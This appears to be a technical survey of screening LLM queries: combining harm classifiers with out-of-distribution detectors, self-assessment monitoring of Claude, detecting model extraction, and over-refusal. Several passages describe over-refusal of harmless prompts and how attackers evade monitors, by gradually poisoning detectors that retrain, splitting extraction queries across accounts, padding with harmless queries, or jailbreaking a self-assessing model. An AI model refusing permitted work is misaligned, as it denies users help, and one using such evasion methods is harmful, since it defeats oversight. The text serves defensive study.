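Suppose the classifier catches 20% of a new type of attack and flags 1% of harmless queries, while the detector catches 95% of the attacks and flags 5% of harmless queries. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among attacks, and separately among harmless queries, a flag from one doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other.

If the service blocks every query that either the detector or the classifier flags, an attack gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of the time. A harmless query gets through 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of the time, so the false positive rate is 5.95%. If the service blocks only queries that both flag, it catches 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% of attacks and blocks 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of harmless queries.

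For routing, suppose the service blocks everything the classifier flags and sends queries that only the detector flags to a stronger check. This check receives 76% of the attacks and 4.95% of the harmless queries. Suppose that, of the queries it receives, it catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | New attacks blocked | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|
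| Classifier alone | 20% | 1% |
| Detector alone | 95% | 5% |
| Block if either flags | 96% | 5.95% |
| Block if both flag | 19% | 0.05% |
| Route the detector's flags to a stronger check | 88.4% | 1.10% |

Blocking on either flag stops the most attacks, but it refuses about one harmless query in 17. Routing stops somewhat fewer attacks and cuts these refusals by more than four-fifths, but it needs extra computation. If the stronger check uses 20 times as much computation per query as the classifier, running it on about 5% of queries takes roughly as much computation as running the classifier on all of them. A person could do the stronger check only if far fewer queries needed it.

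Requiring both the detector and the classifier to flag an input is a poor way to stop a new attack, because the service can't catch any attack the classifier misses. It is better suited to responses where a mistake would be very harmful, such as suspending an account.

On the new attack, adding the classifier to the detector raises detection by only one percentage point. The classifier is useful because attackers still use old methods too. Suppose the classifier catches 97% of familiar attacks, while the detector catches only 30% because many of them are plainly worded. If half of all attacks are familiar and half are new, the classifier would catch 58.5% overall and the detector 62.5%. Blocking every input that either one flags would catch about 97%.

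### When both make the same mistakes

In practice, the detector's errors are rarely independent of the classifier's. The next table shows how much this dependence could change the combined results for the new attack if the individual detection and false positive rates stayed the same.

| Overlap between the flags | Either flags: attacks | Either flags: harmless | Both flag: attacks | Both flag: harmless |
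|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 100% | 6% | 15% | 0% |
| Independent | 96% | 5.95% | 19% | 0.05% |
| As large as possible | 95% | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The rule that blocks on either flag changes little here, because the detector alone misses only 5% of attacks. The rule that needs both flags is much more sensitive. Its false positive rate could be 20 times the figure for independent errors. For false positive rates a₁ and a₂ with correlation ρ, the share of harmless queries that both flag is

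P(both flag) = a₁a₂ + ρ √( a₁(1 − a₁) a₂(1 − a₂) )

With the rates above, a correlation of only 0.2 raises this share from 0.05% to 0.48%. Some correlation is likely, since a harmless query full of code or slang may trigger false positives in both the classifier and the detector.

Overlap between the attacks missed by the detector and those missed by the classifier matters more when neither method is very good alone. If each catches 80% of attacks, 4% would get past both with independent errors, but 20% would if both missed the same attacks.

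Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found shared misses when they studied six threats that had got past a harm classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Three were familiar harmful requests disguised by classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical symbols. The other three covered new harmful subjects in ordinary wording: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling.

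Sangfor's classifier had an F1 score of only 21.6% on the sovereignty prompts. AdaptiveGuard's OOD detector flagged none of the training prompts for either kind of misinformation, so it would not have caught what the classifier missed. For the other four threats, it flagged 20% to 60% of the prompts, which included harmless examples. These results show that both methods can miss the same harmful requests, but they probably overstate how often this happens, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that Sangfor's classifier had already missed and were testing a competitor to their own system.

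Ming and colleagues did not test T3, the detector that Ganguly and colleagues built. Its embeddings might reveal an unfamiliar subject better than AdaptiveGuard's.

On the role-play prompts, by contrast, Sangfor's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. Also blocking every prompt that the OOD detector flags cannot reduce these false alarms and may add more. Routing would help if the operator also sent prompts flagged by the classifier to a stronger check when their OOD score was high, instead of blocking them at once.

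An operator can run both methods on stored harmless queries and count how many both flag. Even without that measurement, setting each threshold at a 0.5% false positive rate keeps the share of harmless queries flagged by either method at or below 1%, however correlated their errors are. Measuring how often both methods miss the same attack is harder because it requires examples of the attacks.

### A single rule for both scores

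Thresholds discard information, because a query just below both of them passes even though the two scores together may be good reason for suspicion. Research on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure, offers a more principled way to combine scores. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule for a classifier that should decline both inputs it would probably get wrong and inputs from an unfamiliar source.

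For query screening, declining to answer would mean sending the query to a stronger check. Let e(x) be the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong if x is a familiar kind of query. Let p_in be the distribution of queries like the classifier's training data, both harmful and harmless, and p_out the distribution of unfamiliar ones. The rule is

escalate x if (1 − c_in − c_out) · e(x) + c_out · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

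Here c_in is the penalty for escalating a familiar query, and c_out is the penalty for failing to escalate an unfamiliar one. If c_out is zero, the rule uses only the classifier's uncertainty. If the two penalties add up to one, it uses only the density ratio, as in the Neyman–Pearson test.

With both costs set to 0.1, the service should escalate a query that could not have come from the unfamiliar source if the classifier's chance of error is above 12.5%. At a density ratio of 0.5, this limit falls to 6.25%. Above a ratio of 1, the service should escalate the query however confident the classifier is. The rule therefore sets a confidence threshold that rises as queries become less familiar.

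A fixed confidence threshold can do much worse. Suppose a query has a 90% chance of being a new kind of attack, a 9.5% chance of being harmless and a 0.5% chance of being a familiar attack. A classifier trained only on the last two categories divides all the probability between them, so it reports 95% confidence that the query is harmless. A second query that is certain to be either harmless or a familiar attack, but is hard to judge, might get a confidence of 60%. The fixed threshold would escalate the second query before the first. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, when inputs can belong to an unseen class, in some cases no fixed confidence threshold matches the best rule.

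The operator doesn't know p_out, so in practice they have to use an ordinary OOD score in place of the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on images, using a measure that combines classification errors with unfamiliar images accepted by mistake. They compared their rule with SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies the two scores instead of adding them.

For a classifier trained on small photographs in 100 categories, combining confidence with the OOD score by adding worked better than by multiplying in all ten comparisons that used the size of an image's embedding as the OOD score. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger set, adding this score gave worse results than confidence alone on all eight collections of unfamiliar images, while SIRC stayed close to confidence alone on all eight. With another OOD score, adding was the best method on five collections but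 worse than confidence alone on the other three.

The theoretically best rule can therefore do harm when the OOD score is a poor estimate of the density ratio. In Gogulapati's experiment, blending distance into confidence also made errors on familiar images harder to find. An operator with no examples of a new attack can't easily tell whether the OOD score is good enough to add. Routing is safer in this respect, because a bad OOD score mostly wastes computation and leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged.

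Narasimhan and colleagues also tried training the scores on examples of unfamiliar images. When the test images came from the same source as these examples, the trained scores beat the additive rule that uses embedding size on five of seven collections. When the test images came from a different source, the trained scores did worse in seven of ten comparisons. Training on examples of past attacks may likewise fail to help with new ones.

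### Training the two together

AdaptiveGuard combines the classifier and detector in one small model. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service chatbot answers questions about invoices and payments. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with about 137 million parameters, to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts from the public Aegis collection. Each prompt was under 100 characters.

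During training, the model also learns to give unusual prompts a different energy score. If z₁ and z₂ are its raw outputs for "safe" and "unsafe", the energy is

s(x) = −T log( exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) )

where T is a temperature. Large outputs give low energy, which should indicate a familiar prompt. With T = 1, outputs of 4 and 1 give an energy of −4.05, while outputs of 14 and 11 give −14.05. The softmax probabilities are the same in both cases, 95% and 5%, because they depend only on the difference between the outputs. Energy also keeps their overall size, which may carry information about how familiar the prompt is.

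A margin loss teaches the model to separate familiar prompts from outliers:

L_OOD = mean over familiar x of max(0, s(x) − m_in)² + mean over outliers x′ of max(0, m_out − s(x′))²

The first part penalises familiar prompts with energy above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with energy below m_out. Suppose m_in is −5 and m_out is −2. A familiar prompt with an energy of −4.05 adds a penalty of about 0.90, and one at −6 adds none. An outlier at −1 also adds none, because its energy is above m_out. AdaptiveGuard's total training loss gives equal weight to this term and the usual loss for labelling prompts as safe or unsafe.

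The outliers were jailbreak prompts from JailBreakV-28K, which the classification loss didn't use. Training a detector on unusual examples is called outlier exposure.

Although training uses energy scores, the finished system uses Mahalanobis distance to recognise unusual prompts because it worked better in the tests. The system averages a prompt's token vectors in the model's second-to-last layer, then measures how far that average is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt. The smaller distance is the OOD score, so a prompt counts as familiar if it is close to either group.

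Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 for each of ten methods, and on 954 ordinary prompts from Aegis. They report a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, but they also say the detector flagged 992 of the jailbreaks, which would be a recall of 94.5%. At the reported precision, it would have flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

That is well above the 1% that the threshold should allow. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances, which are probably smaller than those of new prompts. They also compared three percentiles on the test data and reported the best, so the main result may be slightly optimistic.

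The choice of test prompts is a more serious limitation. Every unusual prompt was an attack, and the ordinary ones all came from Aegis, so a detector that flagged anything in an unfamiliar form would do just as well. Length alone may have been enough to flag some attacks, because many jailbreak templates are far longer than the 100-character training prompts. A long, harmless email pasted into the toll-road chatbot might also trigger the detector. None of the ten attacks was a persuasive request in ordinary prose, so the results don't show how AdaptiveGuard handles unfamiliar harm in a familiar form. Ming and colleagues' misinformation prompts suggest that it handles such harm badly.

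### Retraining on flagged queries

When AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt as unusual, it updates its classifier using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the updated matrix is W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 768 rows and columns and the correction has rank 32, LoRA trains about 49,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Limiting the update should make the model less likely to lose what it learned in earlier training.

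Yang and colleagues simulated these updates on the 992 jailbreaks the detector had caught. For each attack method, they kept 50 prompts for testing and trained on the rest one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). LlamaGuard, trained in the same way, needed a median of four. Attacks that used a fixed template were the quickest to learn, while those in Base64 or Zulu took longer.

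Yang and colleagues also trained a single copy on all ten attacks in sequence, as a live service might. After the updates for each attack, it caught every test prompt for that attack. When they stopped each round of training once detection reached 95%, it caught 98% of test prompts on average, with 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu.

After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts was almost unchanged at about 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard. However, 640 of the prompts are unsafe, so if the F1 score treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, a classifier that labelled every prompt unsafe would also score 80%. When Yang and colleagues retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it caught every attack and its F1 score fell to 80%. Both results are close to what a model that labelled nearly every prompt unsafe would produce.

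AdaptiveGuard may have learned quickly because prompts made by one method look alike. After two examples, a classifier could learn that Base64 text is unsafe, whatever it contains. It would then block every attack in Base64, but also a programmer's request for help decoding a harmless file. The ordinary prompts were all in natural language, so they couldn't reveal this mistake. Testing the updated classifier on harmless text in the same encodings and templates would reveal it.

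Frequent updates take little time with the small model. One update took 0.6 seconds, compared with two seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard. Checking a prompt took 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for LlamaGuard.

### Who labels the flagged queries

Unlike the simulation, a live service can't treat every flagged prompt as an attack. With AdaptiveGuard's detection rate and a false positive rate of 3.5%, a detector screening a million queries that include 1,000 attacks would flag about 945 attacks and 35,000 harmless queries. If the service labelled all the flagged queries unsafe, about 97% of the labels would be wrong.

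The operator therefore needs another source of labels. The existing classifier is a poor choice because it is likely to be wrong about these queries. A larger model can label many queries cheaply, but any attack it misses will enter the training data labelled harmless. People can use context that a model lacks, but they can't read tens of thousands of queries a day. Grouping similar queries and labelling each group once is a practical compromise if the groups don't mix attacks with harmless queries.

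### Poisoning the updates

If the system learns from its users, an attacker may be able to poison it by sending queries that, over time, change what the detector accepts or what the classifier blocks.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much an attacker can gain against a simple detector. The detector flags inputs that lie more than a fixed radius from the average of the inputs in its memory, and each newly accepted input replaces an older one. An attacker can submit inputs that the detector accepts, gradually moving the average towards an attack that it would have flagged at first. In Kloft and Laskov's 2012 version, the detector learns only from inputs it accepts, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the attacker's preparatory inputs all look acceptable.

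If the attacker controls all the traffic, the average can keep moving. In tests with recorded web requests, the attacker needed to replace at most 35% of the original training inputs. Ordinary traffic makes the attack harder because it pulls the average back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the inputs, the expected movement has a limit of

ν / (1 − ν)

measured in radii. With 10% of the traffic, the average can move by about 0.11 of the radius. Across 20 types of web attack, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get the attack accepted. They simulated one that should have needed 15.2%, and it succeeded with 16% but failed with 14%.

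Few attackers could supply 5% of the queries to a popular chatbot. A small service, or a detector that keeps a separate reference set for each customer, would be much easier to influence. The limit also applies only to detectors that use an average. A nearest-neighbour score depends on a few stored queries close to the new one, so a large volume of ordinary queries unlike the new one protects it less.

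In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied the poisoning of a detector that learns normal traffic patterns on a computer network, and developed a defence. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a later account of this work, describe an attacker who adds a little more misleading traffic each week, so that the detector comes to accept the change as normal. Increasing the traffic faster defeated the detector within a few weeks, while increasing it slowly took longer but was less conspicuous.

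Poisoning can also cause false alarms. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which a spam filter trained on emails that contained many ordinary words. The filter correctly learned that these emails were spam, but also associated the words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. A small share of such emails in the training data had a large effect. A classifier that retrains on flagged queries could have the same problem, even with correct labels, if an attacker combined harmful requests with features common in legitimate ones.

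Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period, such as a day, before using it to update the detector. The operator can then check the false positive rate and stop the updates if it rises too far. In their simulations, a limit of 0.5% was reasonable for a detector designed to flag 0.1% of harmless traffic. For query screening, the operator could run this check on a fixed set of trusted queries, and could also limit how many examples any one account contributes to an update.

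### Learning from missed attacks in production

Sangfor uses a more cautious update process, which Ming and colleagues call SESG. They criticise AdaptiveGuard for learning only after its OOD detector has flagged something, but SESG also uses an OOD score as one way to find new threats. This score is the average distance between a conversation's embedding and its ten nearest neighbours in the classifier's training data. SESG keeps conversations whose scores are above the 99th percentile and groups similar ones. Staff review only groups of at least 30 conversations and decide whether each group represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

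This makes labelling manageable, but if an attacker sends only 20 similar queries, the staff may never see them. Sangfor also relies mainly on sources other than the score to find new threats. Its security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, and mostly learns about new harmful subjects from customer reports.

Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, roughly half of them harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, the harmless examples use it too; if it is a new subject, they discuss it legitimately, for example by discouraging gambling. The classifier therefore can't simply learn to block everything in classical Chinese or every mention of poker, the mistake that AdaptiveGuard's tests could not reveal.

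SESG then keeps all the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones. For help with gambling, the updated classifier caught 98.9% of harmful prompts, up from 42.6%, and its false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. When trained without the easy examples, it caught 89.9% and had a false positive rate of 8.8%. For role-play, the false positive rate fell from 66.9% to 1.7% while the detection rate barely changed.

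An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly because it makes the process harder to poison.

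### Self-assessment by the protected model

Anthropic looks for new misuse without an OOD score. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation immediately after it responds. Claude's assessment includes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model can reuse stored results from processing the conversation.

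On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so an attack that both systems missed would not count as a miss. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence that the method adds something.

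Anthropic also removed examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the assessment training and found that detection of these harms hardly fell, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). This suggests the method can recognise kinds of harm it wasn't specifically trained to assess. But Claude would have learned about hacking and fraud elsewhere in its training, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the method can recognise harms that are new to the model itself.

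*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that Claude both answers the user and judges the conversation. A jailbreak that persuades it to help might also persuade it that the request was harmless. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but it doesn't depend on the same judgement. This is another reason to combine methods that are likely to make different mistakes.

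Anthropic uses self-assessment for later review instead of immediate blocking. 凤凰网 reports that using it as a live block would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which requests failed and try other versions. Offline review gives them no such feedback, but the service has already answered the harmful request by the time anyone acts.

Each day, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with many serious flags to the safety team. This makes individual errors less important. At a false positive rate of 1%, an organisation with 1,000 conversations, all harmless, would get about ten flags. If 100 of them were harmful and the system caught 78% of those, the organisation would get about 87 flags, nine of them false positives.

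## Detecting queries meant to copy a model

Model extraction, or training a copy of a model on its answers, may let an attacker offer a competing service without collecting the original's training data. The attacker can also use the copy to prepare adversarial examples, because an image that fools the copy often fools the original too. To recognise the attack, the operator has to find a difference between the attacker's queries and those of ordinary customers.

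### Why copying seemed easy to detect

Much of the research concerns image classifiers trained on private data. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker with enough similar images could train a comparable model without stealing one. The usual attacker lacks such images and has to query the model with others. The KnockoffNets attack uses photographs from another collection, for example sending pictures of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) starts with a few real images and repeatedly alters them using the copy's gradients. Data-free attacks train a generator to create images from random noise.

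All these inputs might be out-of-distribution for the original model. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) tested this in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, using a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Queries from KnockoffNets and JBDA tended to get a lower maximum softmax probability than ordinary test images. OOD detection therefore seemed better suited to catching extraction than jailbreaks, which an attacker can write in ordinary prose.

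### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence gives correct answers to familiar inputs and deliberately wrong answers to unfamiliar ones. The owner first trains the classifier f with outlier exposure, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

mean over training examples (x, y) of L(f(x), y) + λ · mean over outliers x′ of L(f(x′), U)

Here L measures the error of a prediction, U gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the classifier to answer correctly on the owner's data. The second trains it to give low-confidence predictions on outliers, so with ten classes the ideal output for an outlier is 10% for each.

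The detector flags an input if its highest class probability, p_max, is no greater than a threshold τ. A second model, g, supplies the wrong answers. It learns from the same data as f, but its training rewards it for avoiding the correct label. The service combines the two:

answer = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(p_max − τ)))

Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the answer switches almost completely from g to f within a narrow range around τ. If τ is 0.9, an image with a top probability of 0.905 gets 99.3% of its answer from f, while one at 0.895 gets 99.3% from g. Raising τ misleads more attackers but also more honest users.

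Adaptive Misinformation made copies up to 40% less accurate and reduced accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5%. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared it with Prediction Poisoning, which distorts the answers to all queries to disrupt a copy's training. On Flowers-17, a collection of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, a KnockoffNets copy reached an accuracy of 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning. Random guessing would score about 6%. But this comparison used stricter settings, which lowered the protected model's own accuracy for ordinary users from 98.2% to about 91.1%.

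Mei and colleagues list weaker results for Adaptive Misinformation in a comparison with their own defence. Against the KnockoffNets attack, Adaptive Misinformation reduced the accuracy of a copied ten-category photograph classifier only from 87.1% to 77.2%. For a classifier with 100 categories, the copy was slightly more accurate with Adaptive Misinformation (51.0%) than without it (49.3%).

### When the outliers don't match the attack

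Outlier exposure requires the owner to guess what an attacker's queries will look like. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAME* that detection gets worse the less the attacker's queries resemble the training outliers. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier with Japanese characters as outliers, and a photograph classifier with other photographs as outliers. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary queries from three kinds of attack, and includes their own detector, also called SAME.

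| Attack | Digits, outlier exposure | Digits, SAME | Photographs, outlier exposure | Photographs, SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA (altered real images) | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| KnockoffNets (another collection) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Data-free (invented images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

On digits, outlier exposure recognised every invented image but did little better than chance on altered digits, which don't resemble Japanese characters.

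SAME needs no outliers. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the owner's images from partly hidden versions, and a second classifier learns to label the reconstructions. If r(x) is the reconstruction of a query x, f the protected classifier and h the second one, the OOD score is

s(x) = a · ‖x − r(x)‖² + (1 − a) · ‖f(x) − h(r(x))‖²

where a sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is large for images from an unfamiliar source, which the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Altered real images are easy to reconstruct, but the two classifiers tend to disagree about them, which raises the second part. Even so, on photographs, a threshold that caught 95% of KnockoffNets queries also flagged 44% of ordinary ones.

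### Judging a user's whole history

An operator can also look for patterns across all the queries from one account. In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues measure how far each new image is from the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. They expect an ordinary user's distances to be roughly normally distributed. JBDA and similar attacks move each image by a fixed amount, so the same few distances recur. Once an account has sent 100 queries, PRADA applies a standard normality test and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

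For a digit classifier, PRADA detected a JBDA attack after 120 queries, only 20 of them synthetic, with no false alarms. For a traffic-sign classifier, one attack went undetected at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught it, but also flagged many harmless sequences in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat PRADA by spreading queries over enough accounts. Kariyappa and Qureshi allowed their KnockoffNets attacker 50,000 queries, which just over 500 accounts could send with fewer than 100 each. An attacker who knows the method but has only one account could add harmless-looking queries to restore the normal distribution, but would need at least three to ten of these for each useful query.

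PRADA also depends on the attacker using synthetic images. When Mei and colleagues simulated a KnockoffNets attack with real photographs, PRADA's AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Their own detector, D-ADD, compares an account's last 16 to 64 queries with the training data, class by class, and scored above 0.99 on the same task. They estimate that evading it would take thousands of accounts. D-ADD still depends on honest queries being, on the whole, more like the training data than an attacker's.

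### The objection to looking for unusual queries

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that queries meant to copy a model fall outside its training distribution. Many current models learn from large, varied collections of public data, and an attacker may have similar data. An attacker who can make only a limited number of queries also has good reason to choose relevant ones.

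MISLEADER therefore treats all queries alike. The owner replaces the original model with a new one, d, that gives similar answers but is harder to copy. During training, a simulated attacker keeps trying to copy d using cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the owner's images. The owner adjusts d to minimise

(difference between d and the original on ordinary images) − λ · (difference between the copy and d on altered images)

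The final service averages the outputs of three such models with different architectures, because copying works best when the copy has the same architecture as the original.

MISLEADER reduced a copy's accuracy from 87.4% to 40.7% against a data-free attack that received full class probabilities. Accuracy for ordinary users rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%. When the service returned only the most likely label, the copy's accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 71.0%.

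These attacks used invented images, which an OOD detector might also have caught, so they don't test the objection. Cheng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who had images similar to the training data, and report that MISLEADER outperformed other defences, often by more than 5%.

### General-purpose language models

The objection is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, whose legitimate queries cover almost every subject. An attacker can resend real users' prompts from a public collection. If extraction queries have the same distribution as ordinary ones, no score based on a single query can tell them apart better than chance.

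In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested detectors on queries used to copy language models, including Wikipedia sentences and medical questions. On individual queries, a detector designed for unusual text had an AUROC of 0.495, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.701. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers' accounts and 51.6% of harmless ones.

Their alternative compares a window of 1,500 queries with a reference set of ordinary traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

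MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different queries from the window, y and y′ are different reference queries, and k measures the similarity of two embeddings. The result is close to zero if queries are as similar across the two groups as within them.

Testing a window of queries together can reveal a difference too small to see in one query. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in ordinary queries and 0.2 in extraction queries, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Scoring single queries on this feature would give an AUROC of only 0.56. But the feature's average over 1,500 extraction queries would lie almost eight standard errors above the ordinary mean. If only 5% of the queries in the window came from the attacker, the expected shift would be about 0.4 standard errors, too small to notice.

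The MMD detector flagged every window that consisted entirely of extraction queries and 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when a twentieth did. With windows of only 100 queries, it caught about 5% of those in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work for a chatbot. In most of the tests, the ordinary queries came from a narrow task, such as judging film reviews, so Wikipedia sentences stood out. The harmless windows were also random samples of ordinary traffic. A customer who spends a month translating contracts would send 1,500 queries that look nothing like such a sample, and the detector could easily wrongly flag that customer as an attacker.

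*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that used more varied queries. It tested MMD, PRADA and a third detector, SEAT, on batches of 50 queries. One attack, SeqKD, took its queries from a fixed pool of 80% real chatbot prompts and 20% questions from public datasets. Another, QEDKS, generated queries from templates and asked follow-up questions.

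| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Harmless batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The test had only four harmless batches, so PRADA's 25% represents a single batch, and the two zeros are weak evidence of a low false positive rate. The results for attacks are clearer. MMD and SEAT recognised the generated queries but missed nearly all the natural ones. The small batches are probably not the main reason for the misses, because MMD caught nearly all windows of 100 queries in the earlier study when the queries were all from an attacker.

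It is less clear what an attacker loses by using natural queries. With Llama models, SeqKD's copy averaged 61.1% on six tests of ability and QEDKS's copy averaged 59.1%. With Qwen models, QEDKS's copy averaged 63.3% and SeqKD's 57.6%. These scores are a poor measure of how much either attack copied, because the smaller models were already capable. SeqKD's score with Llama was almost the same after 100 queries as after 10,000.

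For a general-purpose model, OOD detection may still catch attackers who generate their queries mechanically. It should be more useful for a specialised service, such as the toll-road chatbot that AdaptiveGuard protects, where thousands of general-knowledge questions would be out of place. In other cases, the operator has to rely mostly on evidence other than the text of the queries, such as their number, their timing, and signs that several accounts belong to the same person.

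### Wrong answers for honest users

A false alarm under Adaptive Misinformation is worse than a refusal, because the user gets a wrong answer and has no reason to doubt it. Kariyappa and Qureshi's figure of under 0.5% doesn't measure this risk well, because their ordinary users sent images from the same collections as the training data. Honest users with unusual images would get wrong answers more often.

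Mei and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection on a digit classifier that an attacker was trying to copy by querying it with pictures of clothing. For each set of honest queries, they set the threshold on maximum softmax probability to accept 95% of them. When the honest users' digits came from the same collection as the training data, 5% of the attacker's queries also passed. When the digits came from a postal collection with smaller, noisier images, 57% of the attacker's queries passed. An operator who kept the first threshold would block more of the attack, but would also give false readings of many postal digits that the classifier might have read correctly.

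Juuti and colleagues likewise suggest returning the second or third most likely class after PRADA raises an alarm. The car approaching a traffic sign could then misread the sign just when the driver needs a correct reading.

Xie and colleagues combine SAME with two responses that don't deceive anyone. The service can refuse a suspicious query, or it can require the user's computer to solve a puzzle first, with harder puzzles for higher OOD scores. With the puzzles, an honest user who sends one odd image waits a little longer for a correct answer, while an attacker's computer has to solve thousands of them.

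## Harmless unusual queries and harmful ordinary ones

A detector that flags unusual queries will flag some harmless ones and miss some harmful ones that are ordinary, even if no attacker knows the detector exists. The false alarms can hurt honest users even when nobody is attacking the service.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 95 of the malicious queries. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flagged query in 527 is malicious.

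If π is the share of all queries that are malicious, the general formula is

P(malicious | flagged) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change the result, because one flag in 501 would then be correct. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, but it usually means missing more attacks. The next table applies MTK's published detection rates for GCG attacks to the same million queries.

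| False positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless queries flagged | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 49,995 | 1 in 539 |
| 1% | 74 | 9,999 | 1 in 136 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1 in 54 |

Even the strictest of these thresholds produces mostly false alarms.

A flag is still informative. In the first example, the detector flags attacks 19 times as often as harmless queries, so a flag raises the odds that a query is malicious from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 526. A second check, with errors independent of the detector's, would have to flag attacks about 526 times as often as harmless queries for half of the queries flagged by both to be malicious. It could do this by catching 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.17%.

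If errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless queries a day would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that day at a false positive rate of 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 2%. In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users, because a person whose queries are unusual today will probably send similar ones tomorrow. Some users may therefore never trigger the detector while others trigger it constantly.

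### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A shop owner who asks about popular shoplifting methods in order to spot them uses much the same words as a shoplifter. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built around such prompts, defines over-refusal as a model's failure to give a helpful answer when a safe and plausible one is possible.

Harm classifiers often flag harmless queries that contain alarming words because they learn to associate those words with harm. For an OOD detector, an alarming word should matter only if it is rare in the reference set. A programming service's past traffic contains many questions about killing processes, so a detector built from that traffic should accept new ones.

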